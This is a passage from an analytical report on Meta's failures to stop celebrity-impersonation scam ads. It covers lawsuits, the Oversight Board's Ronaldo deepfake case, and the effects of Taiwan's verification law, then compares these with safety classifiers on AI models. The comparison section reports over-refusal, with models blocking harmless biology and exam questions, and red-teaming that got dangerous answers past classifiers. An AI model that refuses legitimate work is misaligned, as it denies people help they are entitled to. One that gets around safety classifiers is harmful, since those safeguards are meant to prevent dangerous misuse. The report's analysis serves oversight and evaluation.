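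The European Court of Justice went further in its December 2025 Russmedia ruling. On a Romanian classifieds site, someone had posted a fake ad that offered sexual services in a woman's name, with her photographs and telephone number. The court held that the site had to identify ads containing sensitive personal data before publishing them and check whether the advertiser was the person shown or had that person's consent. An ordinary investment ad with a footballer's face may contain no such data, so the ruling does not clearly extend to most celeb-bait. But it shows that a court can require a platform to ask about consent instead of trying to infer it.

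The European Commission opened formal proceedings against Meta in April 2024, covering deceptive advertising among other subjects, and announced its preliminary finding on scam ads on 3 December 2026. The finding isn't final, but it carries more weight than a plaintiff's allegation because the Commission has investigated. Under the Digital Services Act, the Commission can judge Meta's precautions as a whole without proving that Meta knew about a particular ad, an issue that has occupied the courts in Australia and California.

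| Case | Subject | Latest step |
|---|---|---|
| ACCC v Meta | 245 celeb-bait crypto ads | Judge let it proceed, September 2025 |
| Forrest | Ads with Forrest's face | Judge let it proceed, June 2024 |
| Calise | Ads by dishonest sellers | Before the appeals court, August 2026 |
| Bouck | Penny-stock ads, investors' losses | Dismissed, June 2026 |
| Suddeth | Penny-stock ads, stolen identities | Dismissed in March 2026, renewed motion heard in August |
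| Daigneau and Irving | Penny-stock ads, investors' losses | Dismissed, July 2026 |
| US Virgin Islands | Scam ads in general | Complaint, December 2025 |
| Consumer Federation of America | Meta's statements about safety | Arguments on dismissal, July 2026 |
| Santa Clara County | Scam ads and Meta's statements | Complaint, May 2026 |
| Three crypto investors | Ads leading to WhatsApp groups | Complaint, September 2026 |
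| Rhode Island | Scam ads and Meta's statements | Complaint, October 2026 |
| European Commission | Meta's precautions against scam ads | Preliminary finding, December 2026 |

### The Ronaldo video

The Oversight Board, which Meta created and funds, has examined one impersonation scam in more detail than any of these courts. It can order Meta to remove or restore a post, but its wider recommendations are not binding. Meta answered all ten of the board's questions and admitted making a mistake.

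In September 2024, a Facebook user posted a deepfake video of the footballer Ronaldo Nazário. In it, a cloned voice claimed that players of the online game Plinko could earn more than a teacher, a bus driver or a grocery worker. The fake was crude, with lip movements that did not match the words, and the link led to a different game, Bubble Shooter. The post drew more than 600,000 views, and over 50 users reported it.

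One of those users reported the video as a scam, appealed to Meta when nothing happened, and then appealed to the board. Meta's system gave neither the report nor the first appeal enough priority to reach a human reviewer. Meta disabled the ad made from the post, but this didn't prompt a check of the post itself. Meta removed the post only after the board had picked the case, and then gave the user who posted it a strike.

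Even if an ordinary reviewer had seen the video, they could not have removed it as an impersonation, because Meta lets only its specialised teams enforce that rule. Meta told the Oversight Board that someone has to confirm the celebrity didn't endorse the product, and that ordinary reviewers' ideas of a fake persona "could vary across regions and introduce inconsistencies in enforcement".

Meta's concern about consent is real, but this video was a poor example of it. Meta's spam policy also bans links that promise one thing and deliver another, and a reviewer could have confirmed that the link led to the wrong game without knowing anything about Ronaldo's contracts. The restriction doesn't explain why this post stayed up, because the reports never reached a reviewer. Allowing ordinary reviewers to enforce the rule would have helped only if Meta had also changed how it ranked reports.

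In its May 2025 decision, the board concluded that Meta was probably allowing a lot of scam content "to avoid potentially overenforcing a small subset of genuine celebrity endorsements". It added that real celebrities often have contacts at Meta or extra protection against wrongful removal, which makes mistakes easier to correct. The board based its conclusion about Meta's motive on public reporting, not Meta's error rates, so it is weaker evidence than the facts of the case. But the board also searched Meta's ad library for "Plinko app" and found over 3,900 active ads, about 3,500 of them with video. Several used similar deepfakes, including some of Cristiano Ronaldo. The board also found ordinary posts with a fake Mark Zuckerberg.

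The board recommended that Meta let ordinary reviewers enforce the rule and give them signs to look for, such as watermarks or audio that doesn't match the speaker's lips. Poor lip-syncing will become a less useful sign as fake video improves. A mismatched link or an impossible promise should remain useful for longer, because the scam depends on it.

Meta first responded that "many of the Board's claims are simply inaccurate", according to Engadget's *The Oversight Board says Meta isn't doing enough*. In that statement, Meta did not specify which claims and pointed to its tests of facial recognition. Its formal reply in August 2025 was more accommodating: Meta said it was assessing whether it could change the policy and was working on face-matching tools that human reviewers could use at scale. A year later, Meta's *Oversight Board recommendations* still listed the proposal under "Assessing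 Feasibility".

### Evidence a trial could add

The Ronaldo case shows that a celeb-bait video can stay up for reasons unrelated to the difficulty of detecting deepfakes. Meta had the reports, a rule against misleading links and its own decision that the ad broke its rules, but its procedures did not combine them. It is less clear why ad review accepted the video, because the board's decision does not include the ad's score or how long it ran.

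The lawsuits could fill that gap if one gets far enough that Meta has to produce its records. For the 245 Australian ads, the most useful evidence would be each ad's score before it ran, the threshold that applied that day and any earlier complaints about its advertiser.

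## What happened when laws or enforcement changed

No court has yet made Meta produce its scores and thresholds. But a few times, a new law or a management decision has changed how hard Meta tried to stop scam ads while its detection technology stayed much the same. If scam ads fall sharply within months of such a change, Meta could probably have stopped many of them sooner. The best figures come from China and Taiwan, although neither case was a controlled experiment.

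### The China crackdown

Chinese companies, which can advertise to Meta's users in other countries, spent $18.4 billion on Meta's platforms in 2024, up from $7.4 billion in 2022. According to internal documents reported by Reuters, Meta calculated that about 19% of its Chinese revenue, more than $3 billion a year, came from ads for scams, illegal gambling, pornography and other banned content. The figure doesn't separate impersonation scam ads from the rest.

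After staff warned in April 2024 that the harm was growing, Meta set up an anti-fraud team for China. In the second half of that year, the team cut banned ads from 19% to 9% of Meta's revenue from China. Meta then asked the team to pause "as a result of Integrity Strategy pivot and follow-up from Zuck [Mark Zuckerberg]". The company disbanded the team, shelved other measures that had worked in internal tests and lifted a freeze on new Chinese ad agencies. By mid-2025, banned ads were back to about 16% of revenue from China.

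Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the team was always meant to be temporary and that Zuckerberg did not order its disbanding. He said Zuckerberg told staff working on scams and other serious harms to "redouble efforts" everywhere, including in China. Reuters could not establish what involvement Zuckerberg had. In February 2025, managers gave up trying to bring Chinese ads into line with ads from the rest of the world and decided only to "maintain the % of global harm" from China. Stone said this was part of focusing on the highest-risk harms worldwide. That could be a sensible use of staff, but it reflects Meta's priorities rather than the limits of its ability to detect scams.

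It isn't clear how much lower the team could have gone. If $3.5 billion of the estimated $16.6 billion that Meta earned from banned ads in 2024 came from China, banned ads made up about 9% of its revenue in the rest of the world. The team had therefore brought the share for Chinese ads down to roughly the same level.

New agencies explain little of the rebound, in which the share of banned ads rose by seven percentage points. The newly verified agencies brought in only $240 million a year, and half of their ads broke the rules. Those ads account for $120 million, or about 0.7% of Chinese revenue. Meta also reimposed the freeze in late 2024.

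A fall in honest advertising would raise the share too. The retailers Shein and Temu, which Meta did not consider part of the fraud problem, were spending $17 million a day in mid-2024, about a third of Meta's Chinese revenue. But even if both had stopped advertising, the share would have risen only from 9% to about 14%. Scammers may also have learned to get around the team's methods, which would have raised the share somewhat even if the team had stayed.

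The fall is easier to interpret than the rebound. Meta halved the problem in six months without any reported breakthrough in detection, so before the crackdown it was limited more by how much effort it was willing to make than by its ability to detect scam ads.

### Taiwan raises the price

Taiwan passed a law in 2023 requiring platforms to verify advertisers of financial products. Regulators also wanted Meta to respond to fraud reports within 24 hours. Meta asked for more time and got it, but months later the regulators were still dissatisfied.

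A broader law, the Fraud Crime Hazard Prevention Act, took effect in Taiwan on 31 July 2024, and that September the government designated four foreign ad platforms that had to comply with it, according to Baker McKenzie's *New anti-fraud regulations for online advertising platforms*. AmCham Taiwan's *Taiwan Grapples with Intensifying Cybercrime* names the main targets as Google, Meta, Line and TikTok. Designated platforms must verify advertisers, remove scam ads by set deadlines, draw up a fraud prevention plan and publish an annual transparency report.

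According to Meta's staff, regulators in Taiwan told the company that it now had to verify all advertisers and would be fined $180,000 for each unverified scam ad it ran. The staff calculated that the fines would exceed Meta's profit in Taiwan and that leaving the market would be cheaper than disobeying. Meta then hurried to verify its advertisers before the deadlines.

The staff's conclusion is plausible. Before the new rules, Meta earned $342 million a year in Taiwan from ads that broke its own policies on false advertising or banned products. That was about 18% of its ad revenue there, which implies a total of about $1.9 billion a year. In the worst week of 2024, government scans found 38,139 impersonation ads across the platforms. If all had run on Meta from unverified advertisers, the fines for that week would have come to $6.9 billion.

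Taiwan needed to catch very few of these ads for its threat of fines to work. At the average price implied by Meta's internal figures, an ad with 1,800 views earns the company about $2.30, so a $180,000 fine would outweigh the revenue even if regulators caught only one such ad in 50,000. In the earlier threshold formula, such a fine greatly increases the share of harm that the platform bears. In 2025, Taiwan fined Meta for only four violations, for a total of about $590,000.

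Meta's staff described the fine as applying only to scam ads from unverified advertisers. Meta could therefore avoid it by verifying advertisers' identities, without improving its classifier.

### How far scam ads fell in Taiwan

Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs told Reuters in December 2025 that investment scam ads had fallen by 96% and identity impersonation by 94%. The ministry's *United Against Fraud* (2026) reports larger declines, with detected investment scam ads falling from 77,484 in the peak week of 2024 to an average of about 388 a week in June 2026, and impersonation ads from 38,139 to about 670.

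Meta's tests found that verification immediately cut scam ads by up to 29% in markets that required it. This figure and the ministry's figures can all be correct because they measure different things.

| Measure | Period | Fall |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's tests of scam ads | Immediately after verification | Up to 29% |
| Reported investment fraud cases | December 2024 to March 2025 | 52% |
| Other reported fraud cases | December 2024 to March 2025 | 20% |
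| Investment ads in the ministry's scans | 2024 peak week to June 2026 | 99% |
| Impersonation ads in the ministry's scans | 2024 peak week to June 2026 | 98% |

The ministry compares an ordinary month with the worst week of 2024, which exaggerates the fall. But even if a typical week in 2024 had only a third as many impersonation ads as that week, the number would still have fallen by about 95%.

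A better explanation is that Meta measured the immediate effect of verification, while the ministry measured the combined effect of everything Taiwan did over about two years. Taiwan's measures included removal deadlines and fines, and the ministry also scans the platforms for suspicious ads and runs a website where anyone can report fraud. By July 2026 the site had received 1,105,170 reports, and officials had confirmed about half of them. Platforms get requests to remove more than 20,000 items a month.

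One of Meta's analyses also suggests that verification alone could not have caused a 96% fall. It found that unverified advertisers in Taiwan produced twice as much problematic advertising as those who had submitted their details. If that refers to the total amount, removing every unverified advertiser would have cut problematic advertising by at most two-thirds, because the other third came from advertisers who had already identified themselves.

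The ministry's scans may have become less representative over time. According to the Ministry of Digital Affairs, platforms turn the fraud patterns that the government reports into training data and detection rules. This is a good way to stop known scams, but it makes Meta most likely to block the same ads that the ministry's scanner detects. If scammers switch to ads that neither system detects, the official count will fall further than the true number. The ministry doesn't publish an estimate of how many scam ads its scanner misses.

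Data on victims avoid this problem, because they don't depend on anyone recognising the ad. TVBS News (2025) reported that investment fraud cases in Taiwan fell from 186 a day in December to 90 by March 2025, according to the country's Anti-fraud Command Center. TVBS gave the reduction as 48%, but it is 52%. Other fraud fell by 20%, so part of the drop in investment fraud probably had more general causes. If those causes alone would have cut investment fraud by 20%, to about 149 cases a day, the additional fall was about 40%. The period is short and not every investment scam starts with an ad, but this is the best evidence that fewer people were losing money.

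Police figures are less helpful for measuring the trend because they presumably count only a small part of the removals, perhaps those that followed official requests. The police figures show that Meta removed 26,074 scam ads and Google 418 in the second quarter of 2025, according to Taipei Times (2025). That is about 2,000 a week for Meta, whereas Meta's own total for Taiwan, 10.9 million scam ads from March 2024 to mid-July 2026, averages about 88,000 a week.

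A year after the law took effect, most of the removed scam ads in the police data still used well-known people. About 45% used photographs of prominent business figures, 25% had fake endorsements from media or YouTube personalities, 14% showed industry leaders or tycoons, and 2% used politicians.

### Ads that moved to other countries

When Taiwan blocked unverified advertisers, Meta showed many of their ads more often in other countries. Advertisers can choose several countries for one campaign, and Meta's system decides how to divide the budget. For example, a scammer might spend $1,000 a day, with $500 going to Taiwan and $250 to each of two other countries. If Taiwan becomes unavailable, the system can spend $500 in each of the others. Meta still earns $1,000 a day, and if views are cheaper in those two countries, more people may see the scam than before.

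In March 2025 a Meta employee wrote that the revenue lost through verification in Taiwan had moved to "the remaining target countries" and added, "This would go for harm as well". Meta recovered much of the lost revenue this way, but the documents don't give a percentage, so nobody outside the company can calculate how much harm the verification prevented worldwide.

Displacement also distorts comparisons between countries. Suppose scam ads fall from 100 to 71 in Taiwan and rise from 100 to 110 in a neighbouring country because some have moved there. A researcher who uses the neighbour to estimate how many ads Taiwan would have had without the law would conclude that the law prevented 39. Ads in Taiwan actually fell by 29, and the total across both countries fell by only 19.

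Celeb-bait may move between countries less easily than other scams. A fake miracle cream can sell anywhere, but an endorsement from a Taiwanese newsreader is of little use in Brazil. If Meta's delivery system moved the budget to another country, the scammer would still need a new face and language, which AI tools can supply cheaply. Meta's estimates don't separate celeb-bait from other scam ads.

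Scammers can also switch accounts within one country. When Meta's staff considered closing some of the worst Chinese accounts in May 2025, they expected the advertisers to return through other accounts and wrote, "It's likely the revenue will return". Staff concluded that verification had to be global to reduce scams instead of relocating them, and put the same warning in briefing notes for Zuckerberg. Stone said he couldn't determine whether Zuckerberg received them.

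### What universal verification would cost

Meta estimated that verifying every advertiser worldwide would cost about $2 billion, and that blocking those who remained unverified could reduce revenue by up to 4.8%. That would be up to $7.9 billion a year, based on 2024 revenue of $164.5 billion. Staff believed Meta could introduce verification in any country in less than six weeks, so the main obstacle wasn't technical.

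Some of the lost revenue would come from advertisers other than scammers. If verification cut all banned ads by 29% and no other advertiser took their place, Meta would lose about 2.9% of its revenue. Meta's highest estimate of the total loss was 4.8%, so the remaining 1.9%, or about $3 billion, would come from other advertisers. These would presumably include honest businesses that lacked the right documents or didn't think a small campaign was worth the trouble. This is only a rough calculation from two upper estimates, but it suggests that Meta's concern about legitimate advertisers had some basis.

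A company that verifies advertisers for Google quoted Meta a price of at least $20 per advertiser. That amount is negligible for a large retailer but is a fifth of the budget of a shop that spends $100. Staff considered the price too high, while Stone said Meta rejected the company because its process took too long. Managers also worried about losing income from Verified for Business, a subscription that costs up to $349.99 a month and includes an identity check. Honest advertisers might stop paying for a badge if everyone had to pass a free check.

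Meta adopted what the documents call a "reactive only" stance, accepting universal verification only where the law required it. Under its playbook for dealing with regulators, staff should offer voluntary verification a year before an expected law and ask for time to see whether it works. The next steps are to require verification from "new and risky" advertisers after six months and to seek an extension if a mandatory rule comes anyway. In Hong Kong, Meta's staff helped regulators draft a voluntary anti-scam charter, and a lobbyist reported that the final wording required no new commitments from the company. Stone denied that Meta has tried to stall or weaken regulation.

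In November 2024, staff proposed that Meta instead announce universal verification voluntarily and set its own definition and timetable. They planned an announcement for the first half of 2025, postponed it and then cancelled it because the leadership had changed its mind, for reasons the documents don't explain.

In 2020, Google announced that it would gradually verify all its advertisers, and by 2025 it had verified more than 90% of them. This shows that universal verification is compatible with a very large advertising business, but there are no comparable counts of scam ads from before and after to show how much fraud it prevented.

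Meta's share of revenue from verified advertisers has also risen since, from 55% at the end of 2024 to 70% in 2025. This can't be compared directly with Google's figure, which is a share of advertisers.

### How scammers get past an identity check

An identity check makes it harder for a banned scammer to return. To open an ordinary account, an advertiser needs little more than an email address or phone number, a name and a birthdate, and Meta might not check any of them. If Meta requires an identity document, the scammer needs a new identity each time, not just a new email address.

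Scammers can buy, rent or forge an identity. Propellerfish, the consultancy that investigated Meta's Chinese ad market, found that fake and stolen accounts were common and that people used AI to forge documents in case Meta asked for them. Scammers can also hack accounts that have already passed a check, as happened with verified accounts that Maldita.es tracked. In the rough estimate based on Horwitz's test ads, a $300 campaign could bring in more than $20,000, so a scammer could afford to pay several hundred dollars for someone else's identity.

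The new Chinese agencies had passed Meta's verification, yet half of their advertising broke its rules. A platform may verify who runs an agency and still learn little about the agency's intentions and nothing about its clients.

In September 2026, two years after Taiwan's law took effect, the Ministry of Digital Affairs complained that fraudsters were still rotating accounts. It asked platforms to strengthen identity checks for risky accounts and to block related ones. Over six months, TikTok had removed 45,063 scam ads after reports from the authorities and acted against 784 advertisers. That is about 57 ads per advertiser, which suggests that many ran a lot of ads before TikTok stopped them.

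Stone called verification "not a silver bullet" and said it works best with other tools. The evidence from Taiwan largely supports him, since the fall was much larger when the government combined verification with scanning, public reporting and removal deadlines. But Meta had the other tools in every country, and 18% of its advertising in Taiwan still broke its rules before the law.

### Singapore, Australia and Britain

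Singapore also requires verification, and Meta's estimate of an immediate fall of up to 29% applies to markets with that requirement. In December 2025 the government said it would broaden the rules and, in some cases, require facial recognition to prevent the impersonation of public figures. It also asked Meta for a formal explanation and threatened enforcement if it found a violation. Singapore has no count comparable to Taiwan's to show what the existing rules achieved.

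The Australian consumer group CHOICE complained that platforms had faced no consequences for hosting scam ads, many of them deepfakes of prominent Australians. Financial advertisers in Australia now have to pass verification, and a Reuters test ad failed that check. Reuters reported that Meta could be fined up to A$50 million (about $35 million) for failing to detect scams.

Britain has relied on Meta's 2022 promise to accept financial ads only from authorised firms. Meta had not kept that promise when the financial regulator, the FCA, checked in late 2025. A person familiar with the FCA's work told Reuters that the regulator had seen no material difference in Meta's approach despite regular discussions.

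The FCA can act against the advertisers, many of whom are abroad, but only Ofcom, the communications regulator, can act against Meta. Under the Online Safety Act, Ofcom can fine a platform up to 10% of its global revenue over illegal posts by users, but its powers over paid scam ads won't take effect until at least 2027. Ofcom blamed the delay partly on a legal challenge against the government. Until then, Ofcom can fine Meta over a fake video that a user posts but not over the same video run as an ad, even though only the ad earns Meta money directly.

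### The European Union and the United States

The Digital Services Act has required Meta to assess and reduce the risk of scam ads for several years. In its preliminary finding of 3 December 2026, the European Commission concluded that the risk had stayed largely unchanged over Meta's first four annual assessments. It suggested that Meta verify advertisers, exchange warnings about suspicious content with banks and train human reviewers better. Stone replied for Meta, "We flat out reject this" (Markovic, 2026, *Meta risks hefty EU fine over millions of scam ads*).

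If the European Commission is right, a general duty backed by a possible fine of 6% of turnover was less effective against scam ads than Taiwan's threat to fine Meta for each ad. The maximum European fine is far larger than anything Taiwan has collected, but the Commission can impose it only after a long investigation, which may end in Meta's favor. In Taiwan, Meta could calculate in advance how much each unverified scam ad would cost it.

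The EU's new Payment Services Regulation would bar large platforms and search engines from carrying financial ads from unauthorised providers, according to Lewis Silkin's *European Parliament and Council agree new rules on payment services* (2025). Platforms could apply this rule without checking whether a celebrity had consented to appear in an ad, but they would still have to recognise disguised investment ads.

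Platforms would also have to reimburse banks in some cases. In Agence Europe's *European Parliament/EU Council agreement is “win for Parliament”, says René Repasi*, Repasi, the Parliament's negotiator, described this as a liability for platforms "where fraud started". The platform pays only if the bank has already refunded the customer, and the new right to a refund for impersonation covers fraud by criminals who pose as the customer's own bank. The Portugal Brief's *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (2026) notes that this right doesn't cover someone who pays a fake investment adviser.

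Many celeb-bait victims would therefore have no claim under that provision, and Meta would have nothing to reimburse. Banks would also have to cover losses if they lacked proper fraud prevention, according to PYMNTS's *EU Wants PSPs and Online Platforms to Cover Fraud Losses*, so some other victims could be reimbursed. Even so, the regulation would probably make Meta cover much less of the losses from celeb-bait than the phrase "platform liability" suggests.

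The regulation is not yet law. National governments approved the text by 27 votes to 0 on 29 October 2026 (Berryman, 2026, *Two EU sites, two clocks*). A parliamentary committee approved it on 1 December, and Parliament has scheduled its final vote for 14 December. Most of the rules will apply 21 months after the regulation enters into force, in late 2028 at the earliest.

Newsroom America's *Check My Ads Launches Campaign Pressing Platforms to Curb Online Scams* (2026) describes a US campaign for the SAFE Platforms Act, a model bill that individual states can adopt. One of the campaign's main demands is that platforms verify advertisers before running their ads, much as banks must identify their customers. Check My Ads argues that without a common standard, scammers move from one platform to another. A law in one state could have the same weakness as Taiwan's if Meta's system shows the blocked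 ads to users in other states.

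## What the evidence suggests for safety classifiers on AI models

AI companies also use safety classifiers, which screen requests to an AI model, or the model's answers, for dangerous or prohibited content, such as help with making a biological weapon. Meta's record with scam ads applies to these systems only by analogy. Meta's documents can't show how an AI company sets its own filters, but they suggest which pressures to look for. Most of the public evidence on those pressures comes from what Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has written about its own work.

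### Who notices each kind of mistake

In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, its most capable model for general use, with a classifier that blocked almost all biology questions. When the classifier flags a question, an older, weaker model answers instead. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company expected to frustrate honest users but feared that misuse could be catastrophic.

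Users complained about the safeguards. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, quotes one who joked that the model "still refuses to answer how babies are made", and reports that some sessions stopped mid-task. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), Joseph Perla, the founder of a routing company, said his users wanted to depend less on Claude, partly because of these interventions. In August, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules, retrained it and cut biology fallbacks by about 85%.

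Wrongly blocked advertisers put the same kind of pressure on Meta. Users who want a dangerous answer don't complain when a model gives them one. Anthropic checked that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and sensitive research questions, but it didn't publish the share of those questions that the classifier missed before or after the change. The 85% figure therefore has the same weakness as Meta's removal counts, because either a better classifier or a more lenient one could produce it.

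Outsiders are in a worse position to evaluate safety classifiers on AI models than ad review systems. Because ads are public, researchers can find scam ads that got through, though they rarely see the honest ads that a platform blocked. With AI models, anyone can send harmless questions and count the refusals, but harmful requests that got through are hard to find, because other people's conversations are private and few outsiders can responsibly test a model with dangerous requests.

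In June, an anonymous tester did the easy half of testing a safety classifier, which is counting the harmless questions it blocks. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* reports that Fable 5 blocked 43 of 120 harmless exam questions, including all 15 on high-school biology but only 11 of 15 on virology, a subject much closer to dangerous material. An older Claude model answered all 120. Such tests are useful, but if outsiders can run no others, public criticism will mostly push companies towards blocking less.

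Users can complain about a filter only if they know it has affected them. Fable 5 also launched with a hidden safeguard against using it to develop other advanced language models. After a backlash, Anthropic made the safeguard visible and told Fortune (2026) that it had "made the wrong tradeoff".

### What the published error rates show

Anthropic trained its 2025 classifiers on artificial examples generated from written rules. They increased refusals of harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%. According to Anthropic, the next version refused 0.05% of harmless requests and increased computation by about 1%.

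The company calls the fall from 0.38% to 0.05% an 87% drop in refusals, but the 0.38% comes from an earlier study. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), the paper on the new version, reports a refusal rate of 0.073% for the previous generation, which would make the drop about a third. The paper defines the 0.05% as the share of all requests refused, so the share of harmless requests refused in error may be slightly lower.

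An average refusal rate over all traffic also doesn't show which users get blocked. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the paper on the first version, reports that that version wrongly flagged 1.5% of chemistry questions from a general exam set but 26% of those from a harder, specialist set. A company could therefore publish a very low refusal rate while its model refused many of a research chemist's legitimate questions. The paper also reports that larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes while stopping the same share of attacks.

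A low refusal rate can also mean that a model does not stop harmful requests. *BioFirewall* (2026), a paper on screening AI agents that design genetic sequences, measured how often three Claude models refused to work on toxins and on harmless sequences.

| Model | Toxin sequences refused | Harmless sequences refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82.8% | 37.6% |
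| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.4% | 6.6% |

Haiku would rank first if judged only on harmless sequences, but it refused no toxins. Opus refused nearly as many toxins as Sonnet, with about a sixth of the false refusals. However, a refusal doesn't prove that the model recognised a toxin. The test also measured only how the models responded to sequences, so it doesn't show how well Anthropic's separate classifiers work on ordinary traffic.

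To measure missed attacks, Anthropic relies on red-teaming, in which people try to get dangerous answers past the safeguards. Over about 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts, testers found one serious weakness in the new system, compared with 13 in 695,000 attempts on the old one. The lower rate is encouraging, but with only one success, the true rate could be as high as 0.028 per thousand attempts, above the old system's measured 0.019. Red-teaming also measures how hard a filter is to beat, not how many harmful requests get through in daily use.

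Dangerous requests probably make up a far smaller share of AI traffic than scam ads do of advertising. If ten requests in a million are dangerous, and a classifier catches all ten while refusing 0.05% of traffic, or 500 requests, then 98% of its refusals are mistakes. A company that required Meta's 95% certainty before refusing anything would let most of the dangerous requests through unless its classifier was extraordinarily accurate.

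### What blocking costs an AI company

Like Meta, the developer that sets the threshold loses money by blocking. Cunningham and colleagues write that the first version's refusals and computing costs limited how practical it was to deploy. In several of their experiments, they tuned the classifiers to refuse 0.1% of a public collection of chatbot conversations, then measured how many attacks succeeded. This is a fair way to compare classifiers, but a company that set its live threshold this way would be deciding first how many refusals to accept and then tolerating whatever harm remained, much as Meta did with its revenue guardrail.

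Meta let advertisers stay when they were probably scammers, but Anthropic took the opposite approach with Fable 5. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of requests that Anthropic blocks although it knows they are probably harmless. The company says it made this margin much larger than for any earlier model.

Caution also had some commercial benefit here, though. Anthropic explains that the alternative to a very broad biology filter was to hold back the whole model for weeks or months. Blocking biologists let it sell the model to everyone else sooner.

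By November Anthropic had chosen to wait instead. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that it had "recently paused the general release of new frontier models" until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which were not yet good enough for more capable models, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). This pause is separate from the delay of at least six weeks in training its next model, which he announced in the same essay. Meta's nearest equivalent to the pause was its freeze on new Chinese ad agencies.

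Delaying a product is better evidence of a company's priorities than a statement of concern. But Amodei's passage about the pause doesn't give an error rate or define the standard the classifiers failed to meet, so outsiders can't judge how far short the classifiers fell or check whether the company applies the same standard when it resumes releases.

The financial cost of the pause is also unclear. Anthropic had just become a public company, and its shares rose about 7% at the market's opening after the training delay became public, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. Investors evidently didn't panic, but one morning's price is weak evidence, especially as rumours were circulating that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption. Amodei maintains in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company has given up revenue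 many times for the sake of its mission. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing at a cost and sometimes doesn't.

Efforts to save computation can also weaken screening. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on a chip for running language models, describes how OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to choose what its more compute-intensive safety model examines, and sometimes runs that model separately so that users don't have to wait. If the check finishes after the user has read the answer, OpenAI can still ban the account but can't take the answer back. Meta had a similar problem when it left flagged ads running while they waited for review.

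### Subscriptions, usage and ads

The biggest difference is that Meta earns money directly from scam ads, while an AI company sells subscriptions and usage and earns very little from one harmful request. A request of 2,000 tokens (short pieces of text) with an answer of the same length costs about 12 cents at Fable 5.1's base price. Someone running automated attacks all day would pay much more, but there is no evidence that misuse accounts for a large share of any AI company's income.

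The commercial pressure therefore comes mainly from honest users who might leave. A company can protect this revenue by making its classifier more accurate, which is not true of Meta's income from scam ads. The newer Anthropic classifiers are consistent with this, since they refused fewer requests and did better in red-teaming. But a company can also please these users by making its classifier less strict. Telling the two apart requires measuring both how often the classifier blocks harmless requests and how often it allows harmful ones.

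This difference disappears when a chatbot carries ads, as OpenAI's ChatGPT now does. OpenAI then has to screen out scam ads, as Meta does, as well as dangerous requests. Its classifiers for dangerous requests don't address scam ads, since an ad for a fake trading platform is not a request for dangerous help. We don't know how often impersonation scam ads get past OpenAI's screening, and finding out would require the same kinds of evidence as for Meta.

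### When the harm could be catastrophic

Help with a biological weapon could kill a great many people, which is far worse than a fraudulent ad ruining a family. In the earlier threshold formula, greater harm lowers the threshold for blocking only if the company expects to bear enough of that harm. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it sold shares to the public in November, according to Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. That would not pay for a severe pandemic. The developer would therefore bear the smallest share of the largest possible harms.

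Catastrophes are also rare, so a company could run a weak safety classifier for years without learning that it was weak. Meta's staff ignored most of the reports they received from scam victims, but they had thousands to learn from.

Fear of catastrophe can also push governments to demand too much blocking. Three days after Fable 5's release, the US government restricted access to the model because Amazon researchers had bypassed its cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality, so it suspended the model for everyone until 1 July. It then added a classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding work.

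Anthropic says weaker models that were already available could find the same software flaws. If so, the change burdened programmers but prevented little harm. Meta also responded quickly when Taiwan threatened fines, but in that case the harm was clear and Meta had avoidable failures to correct.

AI companies have more options than a platform that receives a finished ad. They can train the model itself to refuse, keep it from the public or send doubtful requests to a weaker model. The last option makes mistakes less serious, because a student whose question to Fable 5 about natural selection is flagged by mistake still gets an answer. It resembles Meta's requirement that suspicious advertisers in Australia show a licence. However, the anonymous tester, who used Anthropic's coding tool, got an error message instead of an answer.

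### Exemptions for trusted and large customers

Anthropic gives some customers weaker safeguards. Claude Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as Fable 5 with fewer restrictions, and at launch only a small group of trusted partners could use it for cyber defence. A separate programme gives verified life scientists more permissive safeguards for biology. Like advertiser verification, this selective access reduces the harm from false positives without giving everyone the same access, and it depends just as much on who controls the account after the check.

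Anthropic has made a different concession to large businesses. With Fable 5, it began keeping customers' data for 30 days, because examining each exchange alone can miss serious misuse spread over many sessions and accounts. Banks and other regulated firms found this hard to accept. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes Anthropic's response, which lets customers store the data themselves. Anthropic's software looks for misuse and sends any warnings to the customer, without requiring review by Anthropic's staff.

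Until that system is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5 and 5.1 with no data retention. For some of its biggest customers, Anthropic is therefore temporarily waiving a check it considers necessary for detecting the most sophisticated misuse. The classifiers that block individual answers presumably still apply. OpenAI introduced a similar policy a month earlier, according to The Stack.

These arrangements are easier to defend than the hundreds of strikes Meta allowed its High Value Accounts, because a bank has legal duties to keep its clients' information private and Anthropic announced the terms openly. But Anthropic developed the terms with more than 100 customers, whom Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* describes as a self-selected group of large buyers. People who might suffer from misuse were not obviously represented.

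The arrangement should work well when a thief is using a bank's stolen password, because the bank wants to catch him. It may work less well when the customer is a software company that builds Claude into its own product. If a warning concerns one of that company's paying clients, the company loses revenue by acting on it, as Meta's Chinese agencies lost revenue when they turned away a bad advertiser.

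### Which safeguards have evidence behind them

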